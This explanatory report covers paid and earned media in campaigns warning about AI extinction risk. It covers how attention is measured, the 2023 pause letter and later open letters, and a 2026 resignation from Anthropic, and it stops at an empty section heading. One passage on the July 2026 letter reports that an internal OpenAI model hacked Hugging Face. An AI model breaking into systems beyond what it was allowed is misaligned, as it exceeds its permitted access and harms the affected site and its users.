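# Earned media and paid media for spreading concern about AI risk

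## What are earned and paid media, and how is attention to AI risk measured?

Paid media and earned media are marketing terms for two ways of reaching the public. Paid media is space or time that a campaign buys, such as a television spot, an online advertisement or a sponsored video. Earned media is coverage by journalists and sharing by the public that the campaign does not pay for. Marketers usually add owned media, the channels a campaign runs itself, such as a website or a newsletter. Companies mostly use these methods to sell things, but since 2023 people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in disaster have used them to warn the public. Their money and staff are limited, so they have to choose how much to spend on advertisements and how much on getting into the news.

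Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost any mental task. Nobody knows how to predict or control such a system, so building one could cause a catastrophe or even human extinction. "AI risk" is shorthand for that danger, as distinct from job losses, deepfakes or biased algorithms. Scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, have warned about it, as have former employees of AI companies and some of the companies' heads. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, once called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Non-profit groups do much of the organising. The Center for AI Safety published a statement on extinction risk that both leading scientists and company heads signed. ControlAI, a campaign group that works mainly in Britain and North America, wants an international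 ban on superintelligence. The pause letter of March 2023 asked only for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems.

Many people who study AI think warnings about AI risk are a distraction. In Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute complained that sensational stories draw attention away from more pressing questions, such as how much newsrooms may come to depend on big technology companies. A count of articles about AI risk will also include articles that make his argument.

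### Who pays, and who controls the message

Penn State Extension's *Owned, Paid, and Earned Media for Effective Marketing*, a guide for small businesses, distinguishes the three types of media by how much control a campaign has over them. A campaign decides the content and timing of its owned and paid media. Earned media depends on other people to pass the message on, but it adds credibility because audiences tend to trust recommendations that nobody paid for.

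ControlAI uses all of these. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), the group's leaders Miotti, Amadori and Alfour describe buying online advertisements, which are paid media. Their mailing list of 180,000 subscribers is owned media. The 22 press pieces they credit to their approaches to journalists, some in *TIME* and *The Guardian*, are earned media.

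The same outreach led to 14 collaborations with online creators, including the science communicator Hank Green. ControlAI paid for some of these collaborations and got others free. Viewers may hardly notice the difference, but Penn State Extension counts a creator's mention as earned media only if the business did not pay for it. By that rule, a sponsored video is paid media even if the creator writes the script and viewers later share it on their own.

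Open letters are hard to classify because they involve both owned and earned media. Campaigners spend working hours drafting the text, recruiting signatories and publishing the letter on their own website, so the letter itself is owned media. The newspaper stories that follow are earned media, and it seems most sensible to include the organising work in their cost.

### From exposure to action

A message has to pass through several stages before it changes anything, and each stage needs its own measure. The first two rows of the table cover attention, defined broadly as how much people see, search for or report on a subject.

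| Stage | What it means | Usual instrument | What the instrument misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The message appears in front of someone | Impressions, view counts | Whether the person took it in |
| Active attention | People look the subject up, or journalists write about it | Google Trends, article counts | What they think of it |
| Awareness | People know the claim exists | Recall questions in surveys | Whether they believe it |
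| Concern | People say they are worried | Survey questions about worry | How the worry compares with others |
| Salience | People rank the issue high against other issues | Rankings of the most important issues | Whether they will do anything |
| Action | People write to a lawmaker, donate or march | Counts of messages, money or marchers | What prompted them |

Heavy media coverage can still leave many people unfamiliar with a subject. By early 2023 American television was running stories about chatbots nearly every day, but the Columbia Journalism Review article cites a Fox News poll from that April in which about half of voters said they were not very familiar, or not at all familiar, with programs like ChatGPT. Miotti and colleagues at ControlAI say that most of the lawmakers they met, in more than 300 meetings, had never heard anyone explain extinction risk and did not know of the Center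 for AI Safety's statement. They have an interest in saying so, because their case for funding depends on lack of awareness being the main obstacle, but the poll also found low awareness among voters.

Advocates of repeated messaging expect the average person to need at least seven to ten sightings of a message to remember it, a marketing rule of thumb with some academic support. They also believe that returns continue after dozens of sightings, but acknowledge that this has no academic support. ControlAI estimates its reach at roughly 200 million paid and unpaid impressions and says that 30,000 supporters have contacted their lawmakers, or about one for every 6,700 impressions. This ratio is rough, because one person can account for many impressions and some supporters surely arrived by another route.

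The last problem in the table, knowing what prompted an action, affects every stage. Penn State Extension gives the example of a customer who opens a firm's newsletter, clicks its advertisement and then buys something, leaving it unclear whether the newsletter or the advertisement should get the credit. The same problem arises when someone reads about a resignation, sees a ControlAI advertisement and then writes to a senator. Assigning credit requires estimating the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the event or the spending, which cannot be estimated from a view count.

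The wording of survey questions also matters. Miotti and colleagues want people to be aware of extinction risk specifically, and consider a vague dislike of AI insufficient and sometimes harmful. A survey that asks only whether people worry about AI will also count worries about jobs and deepfakes, so a rise in its figures would be weak evidence of growing concern about extinction risk.

### What Google Trends shows

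Google Trends is a free tool that charts relative interest in a search term over time, not the number of searches. According to Google's help page, it takes a sample of searches, divides the searches for a term by all searches in that place and period, and rescales the results to run from 0 to 100. A score of 100 marks the point in the chosen period when the term had its largest share of all searches.

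Suppose that 2 of every million American searches are for "AI extinction" in an ordinary week, and 10 are in the busiest week. Google Trends scores the busiest week 100 and the ordinary week 20. If "ChatGPT" is added to the same chart, with a peak of 5,000 searches per million, the tool rescales everything to that peak. The busiest week for "AI extinction" then falls from 100 to 0.2, shown as "<1", even though people searched for it just as often. For the same reason, two separate charts that each peak at 100 can't show which event drew more searches, so both terms have to go into one query.

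Google's search data are less reliable for rare searches. Moon and Barlev (2026), in *Google search data for psychological scientists*, explain that a zero means the data are missing because too few people searched for the term to pass a privacy threshold, which Google does not disclose. Google also draws a new sample each day, so the same request can return different charts on different days. Moon and Barlev repeated their requests on six days and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement averaged 0.95 for charts without zeros, 0.73 for charts in which up to a tenth of the points were zeros, and 0.06 for charts with more than half zeros, which makes that last group useless. Charts for a phrase like "AI extinction" in a single American state could easily have that many zeros.

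Google Trends gives daily figures for periods of up to 270 days and weekly figures for periods of up to five years. A chart that runs from the pause letter to the autumn of 2026 is therefore weekly, and it doesn't show a two-day burst of searching separately from the rest of that week.

Google Trends works best when an event is sudden and the search terms are distinctive. Moon and Barlev show that American searches about eye pain rose sharply in the week of the April 2024 solar eclipse, and that the increase followed the eclipse's path across the country. A resignation or an open letter can cause a similar spike if people search for the person's name or the document's title. General terms such as "AI" are much harder to interpret because product launches also increase searches for them. Google warns that its index is not a poll, and that a spike means only that many people searched, for some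 unspecified reason.

Researchers often use Google Trends anyway. In *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons (2025) reviewed 360 studies and describe substantial challenges with validity, reliability and generalising from the results. A separate Google service, Trending Now, does give volumes for popular searches, but only in broad ranges, according to *GoogleTrendArchive* (2026), which describes a year-long archive of the service's data. Neither service covers people who use another search engine or ask a chatbot instead.

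### What an article count shows

Counting articles measures journalists' attention to AI risk but doesn't directly measure readers' attention, since a front-page investigation and a short item that nobody opened each count as one article.

Media Cloud, a free archive of online news run by universities and a non-profit, is probably the most useful tool for measuring attention to AI risk. It holds more than 1.8 billion stories and grows by almost 400,000 a day (Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026, *Media Cloud 2.0*). A user enters search terms, dates and a list of outlets, and gets the number of matching stories and their share of everything those outlets published.

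The share of stories that mention AI risk is safer than the raw count for comparisons over several years, because Media Cloud's total volume has been falling since 2022. Bermejo and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect tighter controls on automated access since the arrival of generative AI, or the decline of the web feeds through which the archive finds stories. Suppose 400 of 100,000 stories mentioned AI risk in a week of 2023, and 320 of 80,000 did in a week of 2026. The raw count would have dropped by a fifth, but the share would be 0.4% in both weeks. Paywalls and technical blocks also keep some stories out of the archive, and it handles scripts such as Chinese poorly. It holds a source's stories only from the date it began following that source. Copyright prevents it from releasing the text, so researchers have to open the link to see whether an article endorsed the warning or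 mocked it.

GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, is another free source, covering broadcast, print and web news. El Ouadi and Beskow (2026), in *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT*, found that its sources differ considerably from those of Common Crawl News, another large collection. Counts of coverage of the same event can therefore differ because the collections include different outlets. Klimin (2026), in *ReGKG-2025*, documents an outage in GDELT's main article database from 14 June to 2 July 2025, so an apparent drop in AI coverage during those weeks may reflect only the outage. Duplicates, by contrast, inflate the count. *Quantitative Analysis of Media Bias and Stock Price Dynamics* (2026) reports that many GDELT headlines were truncated or heavily duplicated when tested, and that the study relied on Media Cloud alone.

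Nexis and Factiva are commercial archives that libraries and newsrooms license. Nexis goes back decades further than Media Cloud and includes the text of many articles. Search results depend on which publications the licence covers, and because contracts with publishers lapse, the same search can return a different total months later.

The Tow Center, the research group behind the Columbia Journalism Review article, combined these instruments, using Media Cloud for online news and GDELT's interface for television. Online coverage of ChatGPT rose sharply about two months after its release on 30 November 2022. On television, the business channels, led by CNBC, gave it more time than the cable news networks did. These data give a reasonable picture of who covered ChatGPT and when, but the Tow Center had to interview journalists and academics to learn about the content of the coverage.

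### What attention costs

Advertisers compare prices by cost per thousand (CPM), the price of a thousand views or impressions. Miotti and colleagues take $9 as a typical CPM on YouTube, within a range of about $3 to $23. At $9, the $16 million a year they would like to spend on advertisements would buy about 1.8 billion impressions. It would buy about 700 million at $23 and 5.3 billion at $3.

If 1.8 billion impressions were spread evenly over about 267 million American adults, each adult would get between six and seven. Miotti and colleagues think a person needs to see a message seven to ten times, and they have several messages, so they suggest concentrating on a narrower audience. With a cautious total of 800 million impressions, they could reach a tenth of adults about 30 times each, at a cost of roughly 60 cents a person.

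CPM treats an advertisement skipped after five seconds the same as a documentary watched to the end, so viewer-minutes (one minute of video watched by one person) are a fairer unit for long videos. It also omits the pay of the people who run the campaign. ControlAI's plan has about six of them on $100,000 to $200,000 each, which would raise the $9 CPM to between $9.34 and $9.68. CPM also rises with scale, because campaigns reach the cheapest audiences first. Miotti and colleagues expect that thirty times the spending would bring ten to fifteen times the impressions, so the average price would double or triple.

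Earned media takes staff time, though it can look free because it has no set price. Someone has to know which reporters cover AI, write to them, brief them and find a speaker. If one employee with an assumed salary of $150,000 had spent a full year securing ControlAI's 22 press pieces, each would have cost about $6,800, not counting the speakers' time. Preparation can cost far more than pitching, since a book takes years to write and testimony at a hearing may follow months of meetings.

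The cost of earned media should include failed attempts, but these are hard to see because letters that no newspaper picked up leave hardly a trace. An average taken over famous successes therefore makes earned media look cheaper than it is. Success is also hard to repeat. Miotti and colleagues say that since the Center for AI Safety's statement, no organisation has persuaded all the heads of the top AI companies to sign anything as candid. They think such a statement brings a temporary spike in coverage, and that lasting attention takes a sustained campaign. They want donors to fund such a campaign, so their claim needs checking against the record of the letters.

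A researcher who resigns from an AI company to speak out loses a salary, often shares in the company, and perhaps the chance of similar work elsewhere, and none of these losses appear in any campaign's accounts. Campaign staff also give up income, though less of it. ControlAI's leaders say many of its staff could earn significantly more in the private sector. They would pay each member of their advertising team $100,000 to $200,000 on a $50 million budget and $200,000 to $400,000 on a $500 million one. If the higher range is close to the market rate, each member is in effect donating $100,000 or more a year, so the group's advertising also looks cheaper than it is.

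## How much attention did the 2023 pause letter and later expert warnings bring?

Four public warnings about AI risk appeared within eleven weeks of OpenAI releasing GPT-4, then its most powerful language model, on 14 March 2023. In its pause letter, dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 29 March *Time* magazine ran an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted AI development shut down and thought governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Hinton left Google in early May so that he could warn about the dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, which ranked the "risk of extinction from AI" with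 pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

The press seems to have picked up the pause letter a week after the date it carries. Fortune (2023) reported it on 29 March, when more than 1,100 people had signed. Attention to the letter should therefore be measured from 29 March, which was 15 days after GPT-4's release and the same day Yudkowsky's essay appeared.

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the pause letter. Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, told Euronews (2023) that the institute had not expected the widespread press coverage and new urgency in governments that followed. In September, FLI went further in its press release *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), which said that the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". The available data only partly support that claim.

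### What the article counts show

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles mentioning AI that 18 popular free news sites published between six months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 and six months after it. The sites published an average of 132 of these articles a month before the launch and 842 a month after. The abstract describes a tenfold rise, but the monthly averages show a little over sixfold and are consistent with the total of 5,846, so sixfold is the safer figure. The increase began around the end of November 2022, about four months before Fortune reported on the pause letter.

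The tone of AI coverage also changed after ChatGPT's release. Ryazanov and colleagues used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, and the label for a warning became three times as common. The share of articles with any language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Multiplying those shares by the monthly totals gives about 50 articles a month with such language before the release and about 377 after. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 317. Roughly four-fifths of the increase therefore came from the growth of AI news as a whole, and the rest from the larger share of articles that used such language.

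Much of that danger was unrelated to extinction. Ryazanov and colleagues read 400 of the sentences by hand and attributed the shift mainly to stories about fraud and abuse. The next largest cause was vague warnings about AI, which roughly doubled as a share of the sentences. The articles run only to 31 May 2023, so they include coverage of the pause letter and Hinton's departure but almost none of the Center for AI Safety's statement.

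*Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) gives a narrower count, based on a Nexis search on 8 June 2023 for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". The search found just over 2,000 articles in English since 2005, and about 200 when limited to British newspapers. Interest had picked up from around 2017. Nerlich writes that the subject exploded in 2023 and that the Center for AI Safety's statement caused a particular stir, but she gives no monthly figures for that year. The search probably missed part of the reaction, because it would not have matched stories that used only the statement's own word, "extinction".

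Even among stories about the harms of AI, few cover extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found existential risks in 6.7% of its North American sample and 9.0% of its European one. Societal risks appeared in 50.9% of the North American sample. An article can fall into more than one category, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

The pause letter partly caused this mixture. FLI's list of dangers included propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control over AI. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year of AI Panic*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt points out that many signatories did not believe in extinction risk and wanted publicity for other worries. She is hostile to the whole movement, but she is probably right about this, given how broad the letter was. A count of stories about the letter therefore overstates attention to AI risk in the sense used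 here.

The Center for AI Safety kept its statement to 22 words. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that a long list of proposed remedies "dilutes the message", a remark repeated in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023). The Center for AI Safety's year-end review (2023) listed eleven news organisations that covered the statement, including the *New York Times* on its front page. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, replied that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully", and the president of the European Commission quoted the whole statement in her annual address. The White House press secretary, who had laughed at the notion of extinction from AI a few months earlier, gave a serious answer when reporters asked about the statement. The organisers selected these highlights themselves, but the front page and the official replies are on the public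 record.

### What the polls show

YouGov (2023) polled 20,810 American adults about the letter on 3 April, within days of its release, and found that 69% supported a six-month pause while 13% opposed it. In the same poll, 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. An earlier question had quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have raised that figure.

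YouGov tested for this in a second poll of 1,000 citizens between 7 and 11 April. This time it asked about extinction before asking about a pause, and it listed AI alongside eight other threats. It again found 46% concerned. AI ranked fifth of the nine, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

YouGov also randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the pause question. Support was 57% for a bare question, 61% for the original wording with the letter's warning, and 60% for a version that added the critics' reply. A week earlier, support under the original wording had been 69%. Support may have fallen as the news faded, but the samples were small, at about 330 people per version. Question order may also have mattered, because these respondents, unlike the earlier ones, had just answered questions about the end of humanity.

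Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults on 14 April. After reading arguments on both sides, 51% supported a pause on AI research and 25% opposed it, according to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023). By September, AI Impacts knew of about 28 good surveys on AI that year, which is a sign of attention. But fewer than 1% of people named AI as the most important political issue. Answers on extinction also depended heavily on the wording, with the median respondent putting the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% in one survey and 15% in another.

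All of these polls came after the letter. They show what Americans thought once they had heard about it, but without answers to the same questions from February or early March, they can't show that it changed anyone's mind.

### How long the attention lasted

Search data are better for measuring how long attention lasts. When ChatGPT was first becoming popular, searches about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, were growing but still about as rare as searches about colonising the moon, according to AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?*. In late 2023 an AI governance analyst studied Google searches since January 2022 to test several critics' claim that extinction warnings had drawn interest away from the present harms of AI. The analyst found that searches for extinction risk, and for the people who warn about it, had fallen back towards their average after the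 spring.

The analyst standardised each series of searches by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies. If searches for a phrase average 20 on Google's scale with a standard deviation of 10, a week at 50 scores 3. These scores make it easy to see when a subject is unusually popular but, like Google's own index, they don't measure how many people searched for it. The fall in searches therefore shows only that the spike ended.

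The analyst tested for distraction with a simple causal model of general interest in AI, interest in extinction risk, and interest in a present harm or a campaigner against it. In the model, general interest in AI can affect the other two, and interest in extinction risk can affect interest in the present harm or campaigner. The analyst assumed that the three have independent unmeasured causes. On these assumptions, a rise of one standard deviation in searches for extinction risk lowered searches for copyright by 0.3 and raised searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, by 0.3. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. As a check, the analyst ran the model on people who warn about AI and found increases of 0.3 for the computer scientist Stuart Russell and 0.1 for Yudkowsky.

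These estimates help little in judging the pause letter because the model includes no events. It takes the rise in extinction searches as given, whether GPT-4, the letter or Hinton caused it. The assumption about unmeasured causes is also doubtful, since one news story could easily lead people to search for both copyright lawsuits and extinction. The analyst admitted that the model was inaccurate and the evidence weak. But the fall in searches is visible in the standardised series themselves, so it doesn't depend on the model.

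Miotti and colleagues at ControlAI claim that an expert statement brings only a temporary spike in attention, which appears to be true of searches in 2023. Press coverage may follow a similar pattern. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish news, summarises earlier research that found spikes in AI coverage around technical breakthroughs and policy debates. Monthly counts of articles on extinction risk, running well past June 2023, would show whether coverage was higher after the spike than before it, but the counts by Ryazanov and colleagues and by Nerlich stop too early.

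Searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025 with no visible cause, stayed high for eight weeks, and dropped back to their earlier trend on 2 August. One suggested explanation was a European Union consultation that opened on 6 June, but it doesn't fit the sudden end well. Public curiosity rarely starts and stops so abruptly, so I think a change in Google's data or a burst of automated searching is more likely than a rise in public concern, though this is a guess.

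### Separating the letter from GPT-4

GPT-4 made people curious about AI in the same weeks as the letter, and it was also a reason for the letter, in which FLI asked for a halt to any AI more powerful than GPT-4. So a rise in attention to AI risk in early April could have come from the new model, from the letter, or from journalists who found the letter interesting because the model had just impressed them.

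The estimated effect of the letter and the *Time* essay depends heavily on how fast the interest due to GPT-4 would have faded. As a made-up example, suppose that searches for AI risk stood at 10 before GPT-4, rose to 30 on its release, and reached 50 two weeks later when the press reported the letter. If the increase due to GPT-4 would have halved every week, searches would otherwise have been at 15, and the letter and essay together added 35. If it would not have faded at all, they added only 20. A weekly chart can't help much in choosing between these assumptions, because it has only two or three points between the release and the letter.

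Daily data would be better, and Google's 270-day limit allows a single chart from 1 January to 27 September 2023, which would cover all five events and the decline. An analyst could then measure how quickly searches for AI risk declined after product launches that were not followed by such a letter two weeks later, including ChatGPT and, later in 2023, Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The average rate of decline after those launches would be a reasonable estimate of how quickly searches would have declined after GPT-4's launch without the letter, although none of the launches is a perfect match.

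Search terms would separate interest in the letter from interest in Yudkowsky's essay, because people who had read about the letter would tend to search for its title or for FLI, and people who had read the essay would search for his name. The same method works for Hinton, although it is complicated by his signing the Center for AI Safety's statement four weeks later. For press coverage, the analyst could use Media Cloud to find stories on AI risk, then read them and count those that mention the letter. That count could be too high, since some of those stories would have appeared anyway with a different example, or too low, since the letter may lead an editor to commission a story that doesn't mention it.

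The letter's contribution to coverage of later events is harder to measure. It may have encouraged Hinton to speak out, or company heads to sign the May statement, and if so, some of that coverage should be credited to it. But Hinton may have been about to leave anyway. Only the people involved would know, so interviews would be more useful than search data. The Senate hearing in May, where Sam Altman asked for regulation, makes the letter's effect even harder to isolate because it fell between Hinton's departure and the statement.

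*The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) lists government actions in the year after the letter was published, including President Biden's executive order on AI, Britain's AI Safety Summit and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, who organised the letter, calls these developments part of a growing alarm. He does not quite claim them as the letter's results, which is fair, since the European law already existed in draft before the letter. He also writes that the letter "represented" a concern that was already growing rapidly, which fits the article counts better than FLI's earlier claim to have started the conversation.

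Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* credits the letter with helping to make it normal to express deep fears about AI, even though AI companies did not pause. Its evidence is mostly timing, since voters told pollsters they were worried and governments acted in the months that followed. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter's organisers had lost credibility with AI developers, whatever attention they had gained, a drawback that a count of articles would not show.

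It may be a mistake to divide the credit between the letter and GPT-4. The letter might have gone largely unnoticed in a year without GPT-4, which might otherwise have led mostly to stories about clever chatbots. If so, each was necessary for most of the effect. Campaigners need to know what a letter adds when the news is already favourable, and the spring of 2023 is only one example of that.

### What the letter and the statement cost

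Neither organisation has given a public figure for the cost. Aguirre's anniversary account and the Center for AI Safety's review of 2023 don't mention money. A reader commenting on a copy of the review on a public forum asked how much the centre had spent in total that year, and no reply appears there.

Staff pay was probably the main expense. FLI had just over 35 full-time staff a year after the letter. At the $150,000 salary assumed earlier for a press officer, employing all of them would cost about $5.25 million a year, so the letter almost certainly cost less than that. Ten people working on nothing else for two months would have cost $250,000. I expect the true figure is closer to $250,000, but that is only my opinion about how letters get written.

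Weiss-Blatt would count far more spending. She says that organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use donations as effectively as possible, have put half a billion dollars into work on extinction risk from AI since 2014. In her view, that investment produced the publicity of 2023. She has a point, since a letter needs experts who already hold the opinion and know the organisers, and both take years to develop. But most of the money went to things other than publicity. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety alone ran a computing cluster for about 200 researchers, a philosophy fellowship and online courses, so it would make no sense to count the whole sum as the cost of a one-sentence statement.

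The signatories' contribution is another hidden cost. Most gave a few minutes and their name, whereas Hinton gave up his job.

### The letters of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 FLI organised another letter with a stronger demand, a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 800 public figures had signed the letter by its release on 22 October, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025).

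The Future of Life Institute (FLI) seems to have prepared this launch more carefully than the one in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) went online at 12:01 a.m. in New York, which suggests that reporters had received the text in advance under embargo. FLI also released an opinion poll the same day, which gave journalists a second thing to report. FLI reported that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the current unregulated development. From the 5% figure, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, which would count anyone without an opinion as an opponent.

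By that evening the Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 signatures and coverage in outlets including the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, *The Guardian* and the *Washington Post*. The total later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety, which called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of late July 2026 had 1,224 signatories, all employees of leading AI companies, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post from the day after the letter's release. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, in case the world needs them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. One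 count, which took staff numbers from LinkedIn, put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

| Letter | Reached the public | Request | Signatories | Best-known names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 29 March 2023 | Six-month halt to training beyond GPT-4 | Over 1,100 at first, later over 30,000 | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak |
| Statement on AI risk | 30 May 2023 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Hundreds | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
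| Superintelligence statement | 22 October 2025 | Ban until there is scientific agreement and public support | Over 800 at first, later over 50,000 | Prince Harry, Steve Bannon, Hinton |
| Pacing the Frontier | Late July 2026 | Tools for slowing AI development | 1,224 | Dario Amodei, senior staff at OpenAI |

The signatory counts are not comparable, because anyone could sign the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, while only AI company employees could sign the 2026 warning. Getting 1,224 employees to sign is arguably harder than getting 50,000 members of the public to sign, but it is weaker evidence of public attention, since the employees already knew about the subject.

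Like the pause letter, which followed the release of GPT-4 in 2023, the July letter came out shortly after other major AI news. The public had just learned that an internal OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Mowshowitz says the hack should change people's views on whether to slow down. Any rise in searches or articles that week may reflect the hack as well as the letter, and the hack was probably the more dramatic news.

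Letters could still get into the news in October 2025, two and a half years after the first one. Whether they got as much coverage is unknown, because a list of outlets doesn't show how many stories ran or how many people read them. A Media Cloud search could answer this by measuring, for all four letters, the share of the same outlets' stories that mention the letter in the two weeks after its release. Until someone does that, the only visible trend is in who signs. Each letter since the first has had a kind of signatory that the earlier ones lacked, such as company heads, royalty or the companies' own researchers. If editors need that novelty, the next letter will be harder to organise than the last and will probably cost more per story.

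## Why did one resignation in September 2026 reach more people than the earlier ones?

Jacob Coxon, a little-known 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and announced it on X, where he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Six weeks after 1,224 employees of AI companies signed the July letter, he was explaining AI risk on national television. X has counted more than 170 million views of his post. Researchers had already been resigning over safety for more than two years, and the most-viewed of their posts on record had about 6 million.

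### The resignations and their reach

The table covers the best-known resignations over AI risk from 2024 onwards, so it leaves out Hinton's. The view counts for Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma come from Lichtenberg (2026), *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, in Fortune, and Coxon's comes from the newsletter Understanding AI.

| Who | When | Company | Message | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
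| Jan Leike | May 2024 | OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2024 | OpenAI | The company was not pursuing superintelligence responsibly | No count |
| William Saunders | 2024 | OpenAI | He had lost faith in the company to decide responsibly on its own | No count |
| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | Anthropic | "The world is in peril" from AI and other dangers | About 1 million |
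| Jacob Coxon | 8 September 2026 | Anthropic | People building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030 | Over 170 million |
| Robert O'Callahan | Autumn 2026 | Google | AI is already progressing too fast | No count |

Saunders made his statement to a Senate committee, so X could not have measured its audience. O'Callahan's team at Google was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. Mowshowitz quoted his announcement in a round-up from about the start of October. The table leaves out Steve Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, whom the economics blog Noahpinion mentions, and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who left in the same month as Leike after disputes over safety. Other people have probably resigned for the same reason without any coverage, so the table overstates how much attention resignations usually get.

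Coxon's announcement accounts for 96% of the 177 million views in the table. The average of the three counts is 59 million, but without Coxon it falls to 3.6 million. If the other three announcements drew a million views each, the average for all six would be 30 million and the median would be 1 million. Someone deciding whether to resign in public, or a group deciding whether to help, should expect a result much closer to the median.

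The view counts also cover different lengths of time. Sharma's post got its million views in the first 48 hours, while Leike's got its 6.1 million over more than two years. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that Coxon's had passed 150 million by the afternoon of 10 September, so after about two days it had roughly 150 times as many views as Sharma's.

QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), a column about an earlier viral post, calls X's figures "not-always-reliable metrics". Lichtenberg at one point treats Coxon's 100 million views as 100 million accounts, which overstates his reach because some people saw the post more than once. But the counts also leave out people who heard about him on television. Neither problem is likely to explain a 28-fold gap between Coxon and Leike, unless X changed how it counts views between 2024 and 2026.

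### What Coxon wrote

Coxon studied mathematics at Cambridge and won two medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, from the Polish broadcaster RMF24, reports that he told the *Wall Street Journal* he had moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox* notes that the announcement was his first post on X and that he had never spoken publicly about his fears before.

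He wrote a thread of seven posts. In the first, he said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. In the second, reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), he warned that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power. The third made headlines for his claim that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that executives and senior researchers speak more mildly in public than in private.

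According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post that goes through the thread, most of the later posts concern the race between companies. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but feel they have to get there first because they think nobody else will act responsibly. He did not think a private company should make that decision, and suggested the world might need a temporary ban on improving AI models.

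The post got about half of its views by the first morning and nearly nine-tenths within two days. In *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Us All,' Publicly Quits*, Harding reported 86 million views by the morning of 9 September. By 13 September, paddo recorded 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts. Understanding AI gave just over 170 million views the following week.

Television coverage followed within a day. The news site Zeteo reported that Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper on the Wednesday night that he was most afraid of AI making itself more intelligent. He also gave interviews to CBS and Fox News. The subject then reached people who do not follow technology. The singer Sheryl Crow mentioned the resignation on Instagram, and the celebrity news site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* describes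 two parents approaching a congressman at his daughter's hockey game to ask what was going on, and a minister in Miami taking questions at a Bible study.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, exaggerated when he said in the same article that the message "never broke containment until now". The Center for AI Safety's statement was on the front page of the *New York Times* in 2023. But the record of 2023 contains nothing like strangers questioning a congressman at a school match.

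### What the resignation cost, and who helped

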